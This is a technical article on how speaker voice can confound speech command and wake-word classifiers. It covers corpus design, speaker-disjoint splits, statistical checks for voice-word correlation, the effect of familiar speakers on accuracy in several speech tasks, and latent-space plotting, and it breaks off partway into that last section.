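# Speaker identity as a confound in speech command classifiers, and how latent-space probing detects it

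## Speech command classifiers and how a speaker's voice can mislead them

A speech command classifier assigns a short recording to one of a fixed set of spoken words, such as "yes", "no", "left" and "stop". Engineers put small versions on phones, household devices and robots, where a full speech recogniser would use too much power. Keyword spotting, such as detecting the wake word that starts a voice assistant, is a related but harder task because the model must also reject all other speech, usually in a continuous stream of sound.

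A speech command classifier should respond only to the word spoken, but every recording also reflects the speaker's accent, vocal pitch, and throat and mouth size. If most of the people who said "yes" in the training data never said "no", a model can lower its training error by recognising voices. A model that does this will make mistakes later, when anyone might say either word. Statisticians call a variable that creates this kind of misleading association a confound.

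Researchers look for speaker confounding partly by examining a neural network's latent representations, the vectors of numbers that each layer computes from a recording. They can plot these vectors, measure how they group, or train a probe, which is a small classifier that shows what information the vectors hold. However, the vectors may hold plenty of information about the speaker that doesn't affect which word the network predicts.

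### From waveform to class scores

A one-second recording of "yes", sampled 16,000 times a second, is a list of 16,000 numbers that trace the air pressure at the microphone. Most classifiers first turn this list into a mel spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other, where each cell holds the energy in one frequency band during one brief window. The mel scale makes the bands narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, which roughly matches the resolution of human hearing. *Efficient keyword spotting using dilated convolutions and gating* (Coucke, Chlieh and colleagues, 2018) uses a 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds, which gives 98 full windows in a second. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise* (Baranger and Maison, 2025) uses 64 coefficients per window. With both choices, "yes" becomes a grid of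 6,272 numbers, usually on a logarithmic scale.

A trained person can recognize the word "yes" in a spectrogram. The "y" and the vowel appear as a few bright bands that move and then settle. The energy then jumps to the top of the spectrogram for the hiss of the "s", a sound that "no" lacks.

The speaker's voice affects the same spectrogram cells as the word being spoken. Pitch comes from the vocal folds, which might open and close 110 times a second in one person and 210 times in another. Energy gathers at multiples of that rate, which appear as separate stripes where the frequency bands are narrow enough. The vocal tract, the passage from the vocal folds to the lips, sets the resonances. A crude model treats it as a tube of length L, closed at one end, with resonances at c/4L, 3c/4L and 5c/4L, where c is the speed of sound. At 340 metres a second, a 17-centimetre tube resonates at 500,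 1,500 and 2,500 hertz, and a 14-centimetre tube at about 610, 1,820 and 3,040. Vowels differ mainly in where these resonances lie, so a shorter tract shifts the frequencies that distinguish them. Accent changes which sounds the speaker aims for. For example, some people glide between two vowels in "no", while others hold a single one.

Preprocessing can remove some of this speaker information. The code in TensorFlow's *input data* (2017), part of a widely used tutorial, can compress each spectrogram into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which summarize the broad shape of the spectrum and drop most of the pitch stripes. The coefficients still capture the resonances, which reflect the length of the speaker's vocal tract. The same code shifts clips in time, changes their volume and mixes in noise, but none of these steps changes the speaker's voice. *Howl* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020),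 a toolkit for wake words, includes a more targeted remedy called vocal tract length perturbation, which rescales the frequency axis to imitate a longer or shorter tract.

The grid then passes through the network. In a convolutional network, early layers slide small filters across the grid and respond to local patterns such as an edge or a moving band, and later layers combine those responses over longer stretches of time. The last hidden layer produces a single vector, h. The output layer computes a score for each word by multiplying h by a set of learned weights and adding a constant. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (2025) writes the result as P(C | H, θ), the posterior probability of class C given the input features H and the network's parameters θ, and the simplest decision rule picks the class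 with the highest value. In a worked example from *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (2021), the network receives a clip of "left" and gives "left" the highest probability, 0.8. A keyword spotter repeats the calculation on successive segments and adds a stage that decides whether a run of probabilities counts as a detection.

With a softmax, the gap between two scores has a plain meaning:

score("yes") − score("no") = log [ P("yes") / P("no") ]

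The gap is the logarithm of the odds, and it equals a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant. An entry that varies with the speaker's voice therefore changes the odds only if its weights for "yes" and "no" differ. If the weights are equal, the entry has no effect on the choice between these two words, even if it encodes the speaker perfectly. Ordinary training penalises wrong words but not leftover speaker information, so there is no reason to expect that information to disappear.

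### The Speech Commands corpus

Much of what researchers know about command classifiers comes from one dataset. *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) describes the dataset's second version, which has 105,829 clips of 35 words from 2,618 speakers. Each volunteer was alone in a room with the door closed and spoke into a phone or laptop microphone as a web page showed one word at a time in random order. Core words appeared five times and auxiliary words, such as "bed" and "Marvin", appeared once. A full session had 135 prompts and took about six minutes.

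As a design this is close to ideal. Every volunteer sees the same list, so the voice should give no clue to the word.

If all 2,618 speakers in the released files had left a full session, the corpus would hold about 353,000 clips, more than three times its actual size. "Yes" has 4,044 clips, or roughly 1.5 per speaker, instead of the five requested on the page. According to the version 1 README, reposted in DagsHub's *Speech Commands Dataset*, most speakers said each of the twenty core words five times. This can't be true of the released files, because if even half of the 1,881 speakers had left those hundred clips, version 1 would have more than 94,000 clips, and it has only 64,727. Warden's filtering accounts for some of the gap, since he removed quiet clips and clips for which a crowd worker typed a different word from the expected one. Part of the data also came from paid crowdsourcing,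 and those contributors may not have followed the same script. To find how many takes a given speaker left, one has to count the files whose names begin with that speaker's ID.

Version 2 added five words: "backward", "forward", "follow", "learn" and "visual". Each has about 1,600 clips, while the older core words have between 3,700 and 4,100 each. A browser cookie kept volunteers from recording twice, so the people in version 1, released in 2017, probably never recorded the new words. If so, a version 1 speaker's voice is itself evidence that the word is not "learn".

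The speaker label may also fail to identify a unique person. It is a code derived from a randomly generated session ID, and a session means one browser on one device, most likely in one room. Microphones and rooms alter the spectrum much as a filter does, and on a logarithmic scale a microphone adds a nearly constant offset to each band. A method that seems to find speaker information in this corpus may therefore have detected the recording device instead. A person who used two devices could also appear as two speakers.

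The corpus comes with fixed lists that assign files to training, validation and test sets. Warden explains that a hash function assigns each file by turning its name into a repeatable but arbitrary-looking number. In a typical name, "3cfc6b3a_nohash_2.wav", the first part identifies the speaker and the last digit marks the third take of the word, counting from zero. TensorFlow's function discards everything from "_nohash_" onwards before it computes the hash, so all of one speaker's clips go into the same set, whatever the word. *Combination of Time-domain, Frequency-domain, and Cepstral-domain Acoustic Features for Speech Commands Classification* (2022) gives the sizes as 84,843 training, 9,981 validation and 11,005 test files.

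The official division is therefore a speaker-disjoint split, meaning that no speaker appears in more than one part. Speaker leakage occurs when the same speakers appear in both training and test data, and it can raise test accuracy. According to the README on DagsHub, the rule exists to keep near-identical repetitions from producing "unrealistically optimistic evaluation scores". Someone can easily undo the split by accident by pooling the files and drawing 80 per cent of them at random for training. The average speaker has 40 clips, and practically every speaker with that many would then appear in both the training and test data.

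### Variation, correlation and leakage

Researchers use the terms "speaker effect" and "confound" loosely. For example, Soomro, Kanervisto and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances* that speaker variation may be a confounding factor in a command classifier. It is useful to distinguish three problems because they require different evidence.

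Speaker variation, the differences between voices saying the same word, makes the task harder because the model has to treat a 610-hertz resonance and a 500-hertz resonance from different speakers as the same vowel. A model trained on too few voices will make mistakes on unusual ones, but these mistakes need not be biased toward particular words by which speakers said which words in the training data.

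A spurious correlation with speaker is a statistical link in the training data between who speaks and which command they say, which doesn't hold when the classifier is in use. It biases the classifier's errors towards particular commands. If a certain kind of voice mostly said "no" in training, the classifier is more likely to mistake other commands in that kind of voice for "no".

A speaker-specific rule is a decision rule that works only for particular voices heard in training. The network identifies the voice and then applies a rule for that voice, such as "for this person, a resonance near 1,800 hertz means 'yes'". It can learn such rules even when speaker and word are uncorrelated in the training data. *Generalizing Across Domains via Cross-Gradient Training* (Shankar, Piratla and colleagues, 2018) explains that it is typically easier to learn the word from the recording and the speaker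 together than from the recording alone, so training can easily produce a separate classifier for each known speaker. With speaker leakage, these rules score well in testing because the network already has rules for the test voices. On a speaker-disjoint split, it has no rules for the test voices.

Only the spurious correlation between voice and command is a confound in the strict sense. The command and the voice both affect the recording, so a causal diagram has an arrow from each to the recording. Shankar and colleagues draw nearly this diagram, with speaker features such as pitch and speaking rate in place of the voice. If nothing else connects voice and command, knowing the voice alone does not help predict the command. But if the data collectors recruit different people for different words, recruitment becomes a common cause of voice and command, and features of the recording that reflect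 only the voice start to predict the label. Speaker variation does not create this connection, and neither does a separate rule for each voice, because such a rule still relies on the sound of the word, though in a form that does not carry over to new speakers.

Even when voice and command are independent across the corpus, they become linked once the recording is fixed. For example, the most probable vowel for a resonance at 1,800 hertz depends on whether the speaker's vocal tract is long or short. A good classifier should therefore use some information about the voice to read the sounds correctly, which is one reason Shankar and colleagues give for not stripping speaker information out of the network. This complicates every detection method, because a decision that changes when the voice information changes may reflect sensible calibration, and further argument is needed to show that it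 reflects a confound.

A model that fails on new data may be relying on a spurious cue, called a shortcut, or may just be unfamiliar with the new conditions. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), which concerns the detection of fake speech, uses a causal diagram to separate these two explanations. Its experiments altered only the non-speech parts of recordings. Models trained with standard augmentation degraded severely, which points to a shortcut in the silences and pauses. Combining datasets did not remove this dependence by itself. The approach of changing one suspected cue and leaving the rest alone also applies to command classifiers.

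### What a misleading voice does to the odds

Bayes' rule shows how large the damage can be. Split the evidence in a recording into content (the sounds of the word) and voice. If content and voice are independent given the command, then

posterior odds = prior odds × content ratio × voice ratio

The prior odds are how many times as common "yes" is as "no" in the training data. The content ratio is how many times as probable these sounds are when the word is "yes" as when it is "no", and the voice ratio is the same comparison for the speaker's voice.

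Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, so the prior odds are 1. The content of a clip favours "yes" by 3 to 1, but the speaker's voice is of a type nine times as common among the "no" training clips as among the "yes" clips, which gives a voice ratio of 1/9. The odds of "yes" to "no" are then 1 × 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, so the model answers "no" with a probability of 75 per cent. In use, where anyone may say either word, the voice is not evidence for either, and the probability that the right answer is "yes" is 75 per cent.

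Training worked correctly here. In the training data, the speaker's voice was evidence of the command, so a model that ignored it would have made more errors on that data. If speaker and command are independent in the data, the voice ratio is 1 and has no effect.

If the content had favoured "yes" by 99 to 1, the same voice would have cut the odds to 11 to 1, and the answer would still have been "yes". A confound of this size therefore probably causes errors on mumbled or noisy clips and on words that sound alike, such as "three" and "tree". Testing on clean recordings could miss it almost entirely.

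Content and voice are only approximately independent, because accent changes the sounds themselves. Without the independence assumption, the content ratio in the rule becomes P(content | "yes", voice) / P(content | "no", voice), which compares how likely the sounds are under each word for that particular voice. The voice ratio stays the same. The legitimate use of voice described above is then in the content ratio, and the confound is in the voice ratio.

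A correlation between voice and command in the training data does not show that a trained network has learned it. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested sound-event classifiers by planting a misleading background sound for each of five target sounds. Models trained on that data performed significantly worse without the background in four cases (applause with laughter, birds with wind, cars with male speech, and liquid with female speech). In the fifth, dogs with a clock, the study found no sign that the models had learned the shortcut. Even small correlations may matter. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), a study of text classification, tied the names of particular actors to positive or negative film reviews. With the names in 1 per cent of the training data, the model misclassified every review that paired a name with the opposite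 sentiment, and 0.1 per cent was enough for a marked effect. Neither study tested a command classifier, and the thresholds from the text study should not transfer to voices, which, unlike names, are not discrete tokens.

### Checking a corpus for the correlation

The voice ratio belongs to the data, so anyone with speaker labels can check it before training a model. The starting point is a table of counts with one row per speaker and one column per word. Here is the smallest case that reproduces the 9-to-1 ratio:

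| | "yes" clips | "no" clips |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker A | 18 | 2 |
| Speaker B | 2 | 18 |

Speaker B supplied 18 of the 20 "no" clips and 2 of the 20 "yes" clips, hence 9 to 1 for "no". Mutual information condenses a whole table into one number, the average amount that knowing the speaker reduces uncertainty about the word:

I = Σ P(s, w) × log₂ [ P(s, w) / (P(s) × P(w)) ]

The sum runs over every speaker s and word w. For this table it is 0.53 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to identify which of two equally common words was spoken. The sum is zero exactly when every voice ratio is 1, as it would be with ten clips in every cell.

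The trouble starts when speakers have few clips. Imagine a corpus in which each person tosses a coin before every clip to decide between "yes" and "no", so that speaker and word are independent by construction. If each person records one clip, every row of the table has a single entry. The speaker then appears to determine the word completely, and the formula returns a full bit. With two clips each, half the speakers happen to say the same word twice, and the average comes out at half a bit. The false signal shrinks only gradually:

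| Clips per speaker | Mutual information from the raw table, though the truth is zero |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 bit |
| 2 | 0.50 bits |
| 5 | 0.17 bits |
| 10 | 0.08 bits |

For larger tables, a standard approximation of the excess is (speakers − 1) × (words − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits, where N is the number of clips. For Speech Commands, this is about 0.6 bits. The approximation is unreliable for this corpus because its table has 2,618 rows and 35 columns, with barely more than one clip per cell on average. Still, a raw value of half a bit here would not be a reason for concern.

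To correct for the excess, one can randomly shuffle the word labels among the clips, keep each clip's speaker fixed, and recompute the mutual information. Repeating this a thousand times gives the values expected by chance in a corpus with the same number of clips per speaker and per word. The real value minus the average shuffled value estimates the true link between speaker and word, and the share of shuffles that equal or exceed the real value serves as a significance test.

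The result can be misread in two ways. If a corpus follows a fixed script, with every speaker saying every word equally often, its real value will fall below the shuffled ones because the words are spread more evenly than chance would spread them. This can look like a bug, but it is a good sign. The speaker table can also hide a link between words and groups of speakers in noise. The five late words in Speech Commands are an example. If no version 1 speaker said them and every version 1 clip survived into version 2, about 19 per cent of the newer clips contain one of these words and none of the older clips do. Knowing only whether a clip is old or new would then supply about 0.11 of the 0.39 bits needed to tell whether it contains a late word, and a table with two rows has almost no chance excess to subtract. Checking by sex, age or accent would also be useful, but Warden deliberately collected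 no such details.

### Corpora that take their classes from different people

In a command corpus, most speakers had the chance to say most words. Wake-word corpora are more exposed to speaker confounds because developers often get the positive and negative examples from different sources. The positive examples are recordings of people saying a product's name, while the negative examples can be any other speech.

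*Handling the Alignment for Wake Word Detection* (2023) uses positive clips from 4,274 speakers, 2,945 of them female, and takes its negative clips from a separate body of irrelevant speech. To reduce bias towards a few speakers who had each contributed hundreds of clips, the developers capped each speaker at 100 clips in training. This evens out the positive class but does not put the same voices in the negative class. If half of the negative speech came from women, for example, a female voice alone would favour the wake word by about 1.4 to 1.

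Other corpora take their positive and negative clips from at least partly different sources. For "OK Aura", the wake word of a Spanish telephone company's home assistant, *Speech Enhancement for Wake-Up-Word detection in Voice Assistants* (2021) draws the positives from in-house recordings and the negatives from both those recordings and external datasets. The first round of collection produced about 4,300 positive clips from 360 people. Tang and colleagues gathered 632 clips of "hey, Firefox" from volunteers and took their negatives from about a tenth of Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of read sentences. They also took thousands of Common Voice clips containing "hey", "Firefox" or parts of the phrase, which should reduce the contrast between the two sources. In both corpora, a difference in voices probably comes with a difference in microphones and recording conditions, and a classifier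 could use either to separate positives from negatives.

Coucke and colleagues recorded the negatives in their "Hey Snips" corpus under the same conditions as the wake word, so that a model could not tell the classes apart by speaker, hardware or environment. However, the speakers match only partly. The training set has 1,179 speakers for the wake word and 3,330 for the negatives. Even if every wake-word speaker also recorded negatives, at least 2,151 people, nearly two thirds of the negative speakers, never say "Hey Snips" in the training set, so all the recordings of their voices are negatives. This mismatch may be harmless if the two groups sound alike on average, since a model that meets new speakers can use only general properties of a voice. Coucke and colleagues do not report testing the effect of the mismatch, nor do Tang and colleagues for theirs.

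*Federated Learning for Keyword Spotting* (2018) describes the "Hey Snips" data by contributor and gives different totals. The 1,774 contributors recorded the wake word along with negative sentences, and the training, development and test sets contain different people. The number of clips per person varied widely, with a mean of 39 and a standard deviation of 32. A problem arises if the share of wake-word clips, 18 per cent overall, also varies from person to person, but uneven totals alone do not cause one.

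Synthetic speech can remove the correlation between voice and word. *Training Keyword Spotters with Limited and Synthesized Speech Data* (2020) generated each of the 35 Speech Commands words in 92 artificial voices. If every voice says every word equally often, the mutual information between voice and word is exactly zero. *GraphemeAug* (2025) used voices closer to real ones, from a speech generator that can copy the prosody and speaker characteristics of a source recording. The paper used it to make "Hey Google" examples from the same recordings that supplied other speech, so one voice can appear in both classes. Training on copied voices generally worked better than training on randomly generated ones. That comparison does not isolate the effect of matching voices across classes, because copied voices may also be more varied or more natural.

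## What accuracy on new speakers shows

The counts in a corpus show whether a speaker's voice could predict the word, and a paired test begins to show whether a trained model benefits from training on the test speakers' voices. Researchers train the same model twice with the same recipe. The first time, the training data includes other recordings of the test speakers, which is the leakage described earlier. The second time, the split is speaker-disjoint. The gap is the first test accuracy minus the second.

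The comparison is fair only if the two runs differ solely in whether the training set includes the test speakers. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with recordings of clinical interviews in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*. They set aside 38 of 189 people, divided each of these people's recordings in half, and used one half, totaling 714 segments, as the test set for both runs. The speaker-disjoint training set had 5,117 segments from the other 151 people. The shared-speaker set replaced 714 of these with the unused halves from the test speakers. Many studies instead draw two separate splits, which also changes the test clips, so a few speakers who mumble can shift the result.

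The gap between accuracy on familiar speakers and accuracy on new ones measures how much it helps to have the test speakers in the training data. The model can benefit from speaker-specific rules, from a nearly identical second take of the same word, or from the speaker's microphone and room. If each person has only one label, the model can also recognise the person and repeat the label.

A spurious correlation that holds for whole groups of speakers leaves no gap between accuracy on familiar speakers and accuracy on new ones. Suppose women recorded 90 per cent of the "yes" clips and men recorded 90 per cent of the "no" clips, in both the training and test data. A model that responds only to the speaker's sex then scores 90 per cent on both familiar and new speakers. In use, if women and men are equally likely to say either word, it scores 50 per cent. Wake-word corpora carry this risk when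 different people are recruited for the two classes, because test speakers are usually recruited in the same way as training speakers.

### The gap in command classifiers

Two recent studies ran a version of the paired test on Speech Commands. Izotov and Velichko (2025), in *Speech Command Recognition Using LogNNet Reservoir Computing for Embedded Systems*, trained a tiny network for a microcontroller on "go", "stop", "left" and "right". It scored 94.64 per cent on a random split and 92.04 per cent on new speakers. Across the four methods they tried for condensing the sound into a short list of numbers, the random split overstated accuracy by 1.46 to 2.99 points.

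The gap of 2.6 points means the network got 7.96 per cent of clips wrong instead of 5.36, an increase of almost half. With about 3,000 test clips in each split, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.6 points if every clip were independent. Clips from the same person are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, used all 35 words and found no significant difference between their model's accuracy on the official speaker-disjoint split (93.1 per cent) and on a random one (92.5 per cent; p = 0.38). However, the model is unusual because its training penalises any trace of which of ten arbitrary groups of speakers a clip came from. This may have removed some of the benefit of familiar voices.

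Repeated takes could also explain why the two studies disagree. Izotov and Velichko trained on about 12,000 clips of four words from at most 1,881 speakers. That averages at least 6.5 clips per speaker, or more than one take of each word, so the training data often contained the test speaker saying the test word. Eid and colleagues trained on 20,000 clips of 35 words from 2,618 speakers. That averages 7.6 clips per speaker, so a second take of a test clip would have been much rarer.

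Researchers still sometimes use their own split instead of the official one. *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs* (2025), for example, uses a custom 80-20 split of a ten-command subset. If a split like this assigns clips at random rather than by speaker, the measured accuracy may be a few points too high.

### Commands from other corpora

Each of these tests uses a single corpus. Baranger and Maison trained on Speech Commands and also tested on two outside corpora. They built 40 models, with 20,000 to 37 million parameters, by varying the number and width of the layers in five architectures. They trained each model on clean clips, on clips with parts of the spectrogram masked and the speed changed, and on clips mixed with vehicle noise, with explosions and gunshots, or with both.

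Baranger and Maison made three noisy copies of the official test set. The first copy uses the training noises, the second uses other recordings of the same kinds of noise, and the third uses MUSAN, a public collection of music, speech and noise. The outside tests are about 28,000 Common Voice clips of "yes", "no" and the ten digits, and about 4,000 clips of digits from a Texas Instruments corpus. These are the best models' error rates, in per cent:

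| Test set | Mel spectrogram, clean training | Mel spectrogram, noise training | HuBERT features, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official test set | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| With training noises | 13.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| With similar noises | 15.0 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| With MUSAN noises | 12.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Texas Instruments | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Common Voice | 2.8 | 5.4 | 2.0 |

Noise training cut the errors on the noisy copies by half or more, but it nearly doubled the error rate on Common Voice. On the Texas Instruments digits, the error rate rose from 0.4 to 0.5 per cent, a difference of about four clips, but the average result over all 40 models was also worse. Baranger and Maison add the change in accuracy on the official test set to the change on the outside corpus. With both kinds of noise, the total was minus 5 points for Texas Instruments and minus 9 for Common Voice.

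Accuracy on new speakers recovered when Baranger and Maison fed their classifiers the internal vectors of HuBERT, with its weights frozen. HuBERT is a self-supervised speech model, pre-trained on unlabelled speech for reuse in other tasks. The best error rate fell to 2.0 per cent on Common Voice, and on Texas Instruments only about one clip in 4,000 was misclassified. This version of HuBERT had also been trained to transcribe speech, so the improvement may come from practice at recognising words rather than from exposure to more voices.

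Baranger and Maison's robustness score compares the gap between a model's accuracy on the official test set and its accuracy on Common Voice before and after a change in training. Training with vehicle noise gave a score of 30.41, but this figure needs careful interpretation. The score averages ratios, so a single model with nearly equal accuracies on the two sets can dominate it. It also rises when a model's accuracy on the official test set falls toward its accuracy on Common Voice. With vehicle noise, the total change in accuracy was minus 6 points.

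Baranger and Maison describe the Common Voice results as performance on unseen speakers, but the speakers in the official test set are also new to the models. Moving to Common Voice also changes the microphones, the rooms, the mix of accents and the silence around each word, and it cuts the vocabulary from 35 words to 12. The error rates after clean training are nearly equal, at 2.7 and 2.8 per cent, but this doesn't show that the new recordings are no harder to classify, because "yes", "no" and the digits are probably easier to tell apart than all 35 words. The harm from noise training may also have little to do with voices. A paired test within Common Voice would isolate the effect of the speaker better, as would recording the same new people on both kinds of equipment.

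### Other speech tasks

Outside command recognition, the gap between accuracy on familiar and new speakers can be large. In Yeh and colleagues' size-matched test of depression detection, a fine-tuned version of wav2vec 2.0, another self-supervised speech model, was right on 97.65 per cent of segments when its training data included the test speakers and on 58.74 per cent when it didn't. Always answering "not depressed" would be right for about 70 per cent of participants, since 133 of the 189 were not depressed. Each participant gave one interview and has one label, so a model that recognises a speaker from its training data can give the right label without detecting depression.

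Accent is also fixed for each speaker. *Revisiting Accent Classification with DistilHuBERT* (He and Beigi, 2026) used a corpus of 24 speakers, four for each of six first languages. Its classifier was right on every test clip when the training and test sets shared speakers, and on an average of 81.40 per cent when one speaker per accent was held out. The loss is about half as large as for depression, presumably because an accent, unlike depression, is plainly audible in a new voice. Another classifier in the paper, also trained with shared speakers, scored 99.76 per cent within the corpus but only 44.52 per cent on recordings from outside it.

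The largest drops come from emotion recognition. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested seven published classifiers on three corpora of acted speech. Accuracy fell by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points on new speakers across the 21 pairs of classifier and corpus. The largest drop, from 88.12 to 25.00 per cent, was for a convolutional network on a corpus of four speakers and seven emotions, where guessing gives 14.3 per cent. The network had only two speakers to train on, because one was held out for testing and one for validation. The smallest drop, from 96.79 to 89.91 per cent, was for a classifier built on frozen wav2vec 2.0 vectors.

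Every actor in the acted-speech corpora recorded every emotion, so a model that identified the actor perfectly and used nothing else from the recording would do little better than guessing. Baah-Mensah and Owusu's conclusion that most of the published performance on acted speech is speaker recognition and not emotion recognition therefore can't be literally right. To reach 88 per cent, the network must have learned something about how emotions sound, but in a form that works only for those actors. It might have learned a speaker-specific rule, for example that one woman is angry whenever her pitch passes 250 hertz. In the odds formula from the previous section, the voice ratio is close to 1 and the problem is in the content ratio.

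Altered copies of recordings may also account for part of the drop. In several of the original papers, researchers made pitch-shifted or stretched copies of each recording before splitting the data, so a test clip could be an altered copy of a training clip. Baah-Mensah and Owusu reproduced this in the shared-speaker runs. Four of the seven classifiers used such copies and lost between 29 and 63 points, while the other three lost between 7 and 31. On each of the three corpora, every classifier with copies lost more than every classifier without them.

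An extra check in the audit points to the copies even more clearly. One of the four classifiers lost 31 points on a corpus with 749 clips, 107 speakers and seven emotions, an average of one clip per speaker for each emotion. If the clips are evenly spread, a random split without copies would give the model no other example of the test speaker expressing the test emotion, so it would have little from which to learn a speaker-specific rule. The three classifiers without copies are better evidence for such rules, and their losses are smaller.

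Accuracy falls much less in transcription. Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026) first split the recordings for 13 of the African languages in their *WAXAL* corpus at random, and later made the splits speaker-disjoint. They fine-tuned three large speech models on each version. With the speaker-disjoint splits, the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words, rose by 2.00 to 3.17 percentage points from a starting level of 40 to 46 per cent. They report that over 94 per cent of the benefit of fine-tuning remained across the three models combined, and take this to mean that the models learned general features of speech. For MMS-1B alone, their averages give about 82 per cent, although its average before fine-tuning leaves out two of the languages. The two versions also have different test recordings.

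### Why the losses differ

| Task | Speakers in the corpus | One label per speaker? | Loss on new speakers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (Baah-Mensah and Owusu) | 4 to 24 | No | 6.9 to 63.1 |
| Depression (Yeh and colleagues) | 189 | Yes | 38.9 |
| Accent (He and Beigi) | 24 | Yes | 18.6 |
| Transcription (Diack and colleagues) | 165 to 240 per language | No | 2.0 to 3.2 |
| Four commands (Izotov and Velichko) | Up to 1,881 | No | 1.5 to 3.0 |
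| 35 commands (Eid and colleagues) | 2,618 | No | None |

With four speakers, a rule that works for only one voice covers a quarter of the data, so learning it reduces training error substantially. With 2,618 speakers, such a rule covers at most a few dozen clips for a typical speaker, and a network reduces its training error far more by learning what all speakers have in common. But having many speakers doesn't prevent a network from relying on speaker identity in a task like depression detection, where each voice has a single label and the cue shared across speakers is faint.

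Pre-training seems to help in some tasks and not in others. Baah-Mensah and Owusu suggest that their wav2vec 2.0 classifier stayed accurate on new speakers because the pre-trained vectors are largely free of speaker information. The depression study makes this doubtful, because Yeh and colleagues could identify which of 38 people was speaking from a frozen wav2vec 2.0 model with 96 per cent accuracy. A better explanation may be that the vectors also contain general cues to emotion, which are easier to use than a separate rule for each actor.

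Random splits can also leak the content of the speech. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) measures the effects of familiar speakers and familiar sentences separately in a transcription task. For new speakers, the character error rate was 2.58 per cent on sentences that other people had read in the training data and 6.42 per cent on new sentences. For known speakers reading new sentences, it was 5.02 per cent. Familiar sentences therefore lowered the error rate by nearly 4 points, and familiar speakers lowered it by about 1.4. Command classifiers don't have this problem, because every test word is in the training data whether the split is random or by speaker.

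Results can depend more on which speakers are in the test set than on whether they are new. In *The Influence of Dataset Partitioning on Dysfluency Detection Systems*, Bayerl, Wagner and colleagues (2022) studied how well systems detect stuttering in podcasts. Random splits gave only slightly better results than holding out whole podcasts. But when they held out one podcast at a time, the F1 score for repeated sounds ranged from 0.19 to 0.70. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed cases with false alarms. Some of that range has nothing to do with voices, since repeated sounds occurred in 1.6 per cent of clips in the lowest-scoring podcast and 29 per cent in the highest-scoring one. Still, the result of a single speaker-disjoint split can depend on which speakers are held out, so it is better to repeat the test with different ones.

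### Errors speaker by speaker

An average over new speakers can also hide large differences between them. In *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025), recall averaged over the emotions was above 0.75 for fewer than 10 per cent of speakers and above 0.5 for about 60 per cent. Judging such a spread requires knowing how much of it would arise by chance.

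Take a command classifier that gets 17.25 per cent of clips wrong, and suppose that it is equally good for everyone. If each speaker has n clips and the overall error rate is p, the standard deviation of the speakers' error rates is

√[ p(1 − p) / n ] = √[ 0.1725 × 0.8275 / 20 ] ≈ 0.084

for 20 clips each, or about 8.4 points. Among 100 such speakers, about two would have no errors at all and about four would have at least seven errors out of 20, a rate of 35 per cent or more. Someone looking at the second group might well conclude that the classifier fails on their voices.

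A standard deviation clearly larger than 8.4 points suggests that accuracy really differs between speakers. With 100 speakers, chance alone would usually produce a value between 7.2 and 9.6. If the observed value is 12, the part that chance doesn't explain is √(12² − 8.4²), or about 8.6 points, because variances add.

That remainder could come from the voice, the microphone or the mix of words. Someone who recorded mostly "three" and "tree" will have more errors than someone who recorded mostly "yes". To remove the effect of the words, one can shuffle the correct and incorrect outcomes among all clips of the same word and recompute the spread many times. Shuffling doesn't change each word's error rate or each speaker's mix of words, and it also accounts for speakers having different numbers of clips. It can't separate the voice from the microphone in Speech Commands, where the two vary together.

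The test becomes weaker as classifiers improve, because there are fewer errors to analyse. Baranger and Maison's best model had an error rate of 1.5 per cent, or about 165 mistakes on the roughly 11,000 official test clips. If these clips come from about a tenth of the corpus's speakers, that is fewer than one mistake per speaker. Adding noise to the test clips would produce more errors, but they might be of a different kind.

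Few studies of command classifiers report error rates for individual speakers or groups, and Speech Commands has no labels for sex, age or accent. Recent evidence comes from related tasks. *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me* (2026) measures differences by sex, age and accent in wake-word detection and looks for training methods that reduce them without using demographic labels. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) tested two models that transcribe speech sounds. The models' error rates for speakers in the "Latino" accent group of one corpus were 5.7 and 6.3 points above the overall mean. On WAXAL, one of the models had an error rate 6.7 points higher for women than for men.

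Differences like these don't establish a confound, since too few training voices of one kind would also produce them. A learned correlation pushes the errors towards particular commands. If low-pitched speakers mostly said "no" in training, for example, wrong answers of "no" should be more common for low voices than for high ones. Checking this requires no demographic labels, because pitch can be measured from the recordings. Even if the pattern appears, the cause may be that "go" and "no" sound more alike in low voices. Retraining with equal numbers of each word from low and high voices would help to identify the cause, because the extra errors should become less common if they came from a learned correlation but remain if they came from similar sounds.

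## Plotting the latent space by command and by speaker

An accurate classifier makes too few mistakes for its errors to reveal much about individual voices. Its latent representations provide more data, because every clip produces a vector at every layer, whether or not the network classifies the command correctly. Researchers often plot these vectors in two dimensions, with similar vectors close together, and check whether the points group by command or by speaker.

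### Making the plot

The plot uses clips from a set of speakers who each said the same few commands. Twenty speakers and ten commands, with one clip for each combination, make 200 clips. Each clip goes through the trained network, and the output of one layer represents it. If that layer produces a vector for each short stretch of time, averaging these gives a single vector per clip. A projection method such as t-SNE then reduces each vector to two coordinates. Two copies of the plot show the dots in the same places, one coloured by command and the other by speaker.

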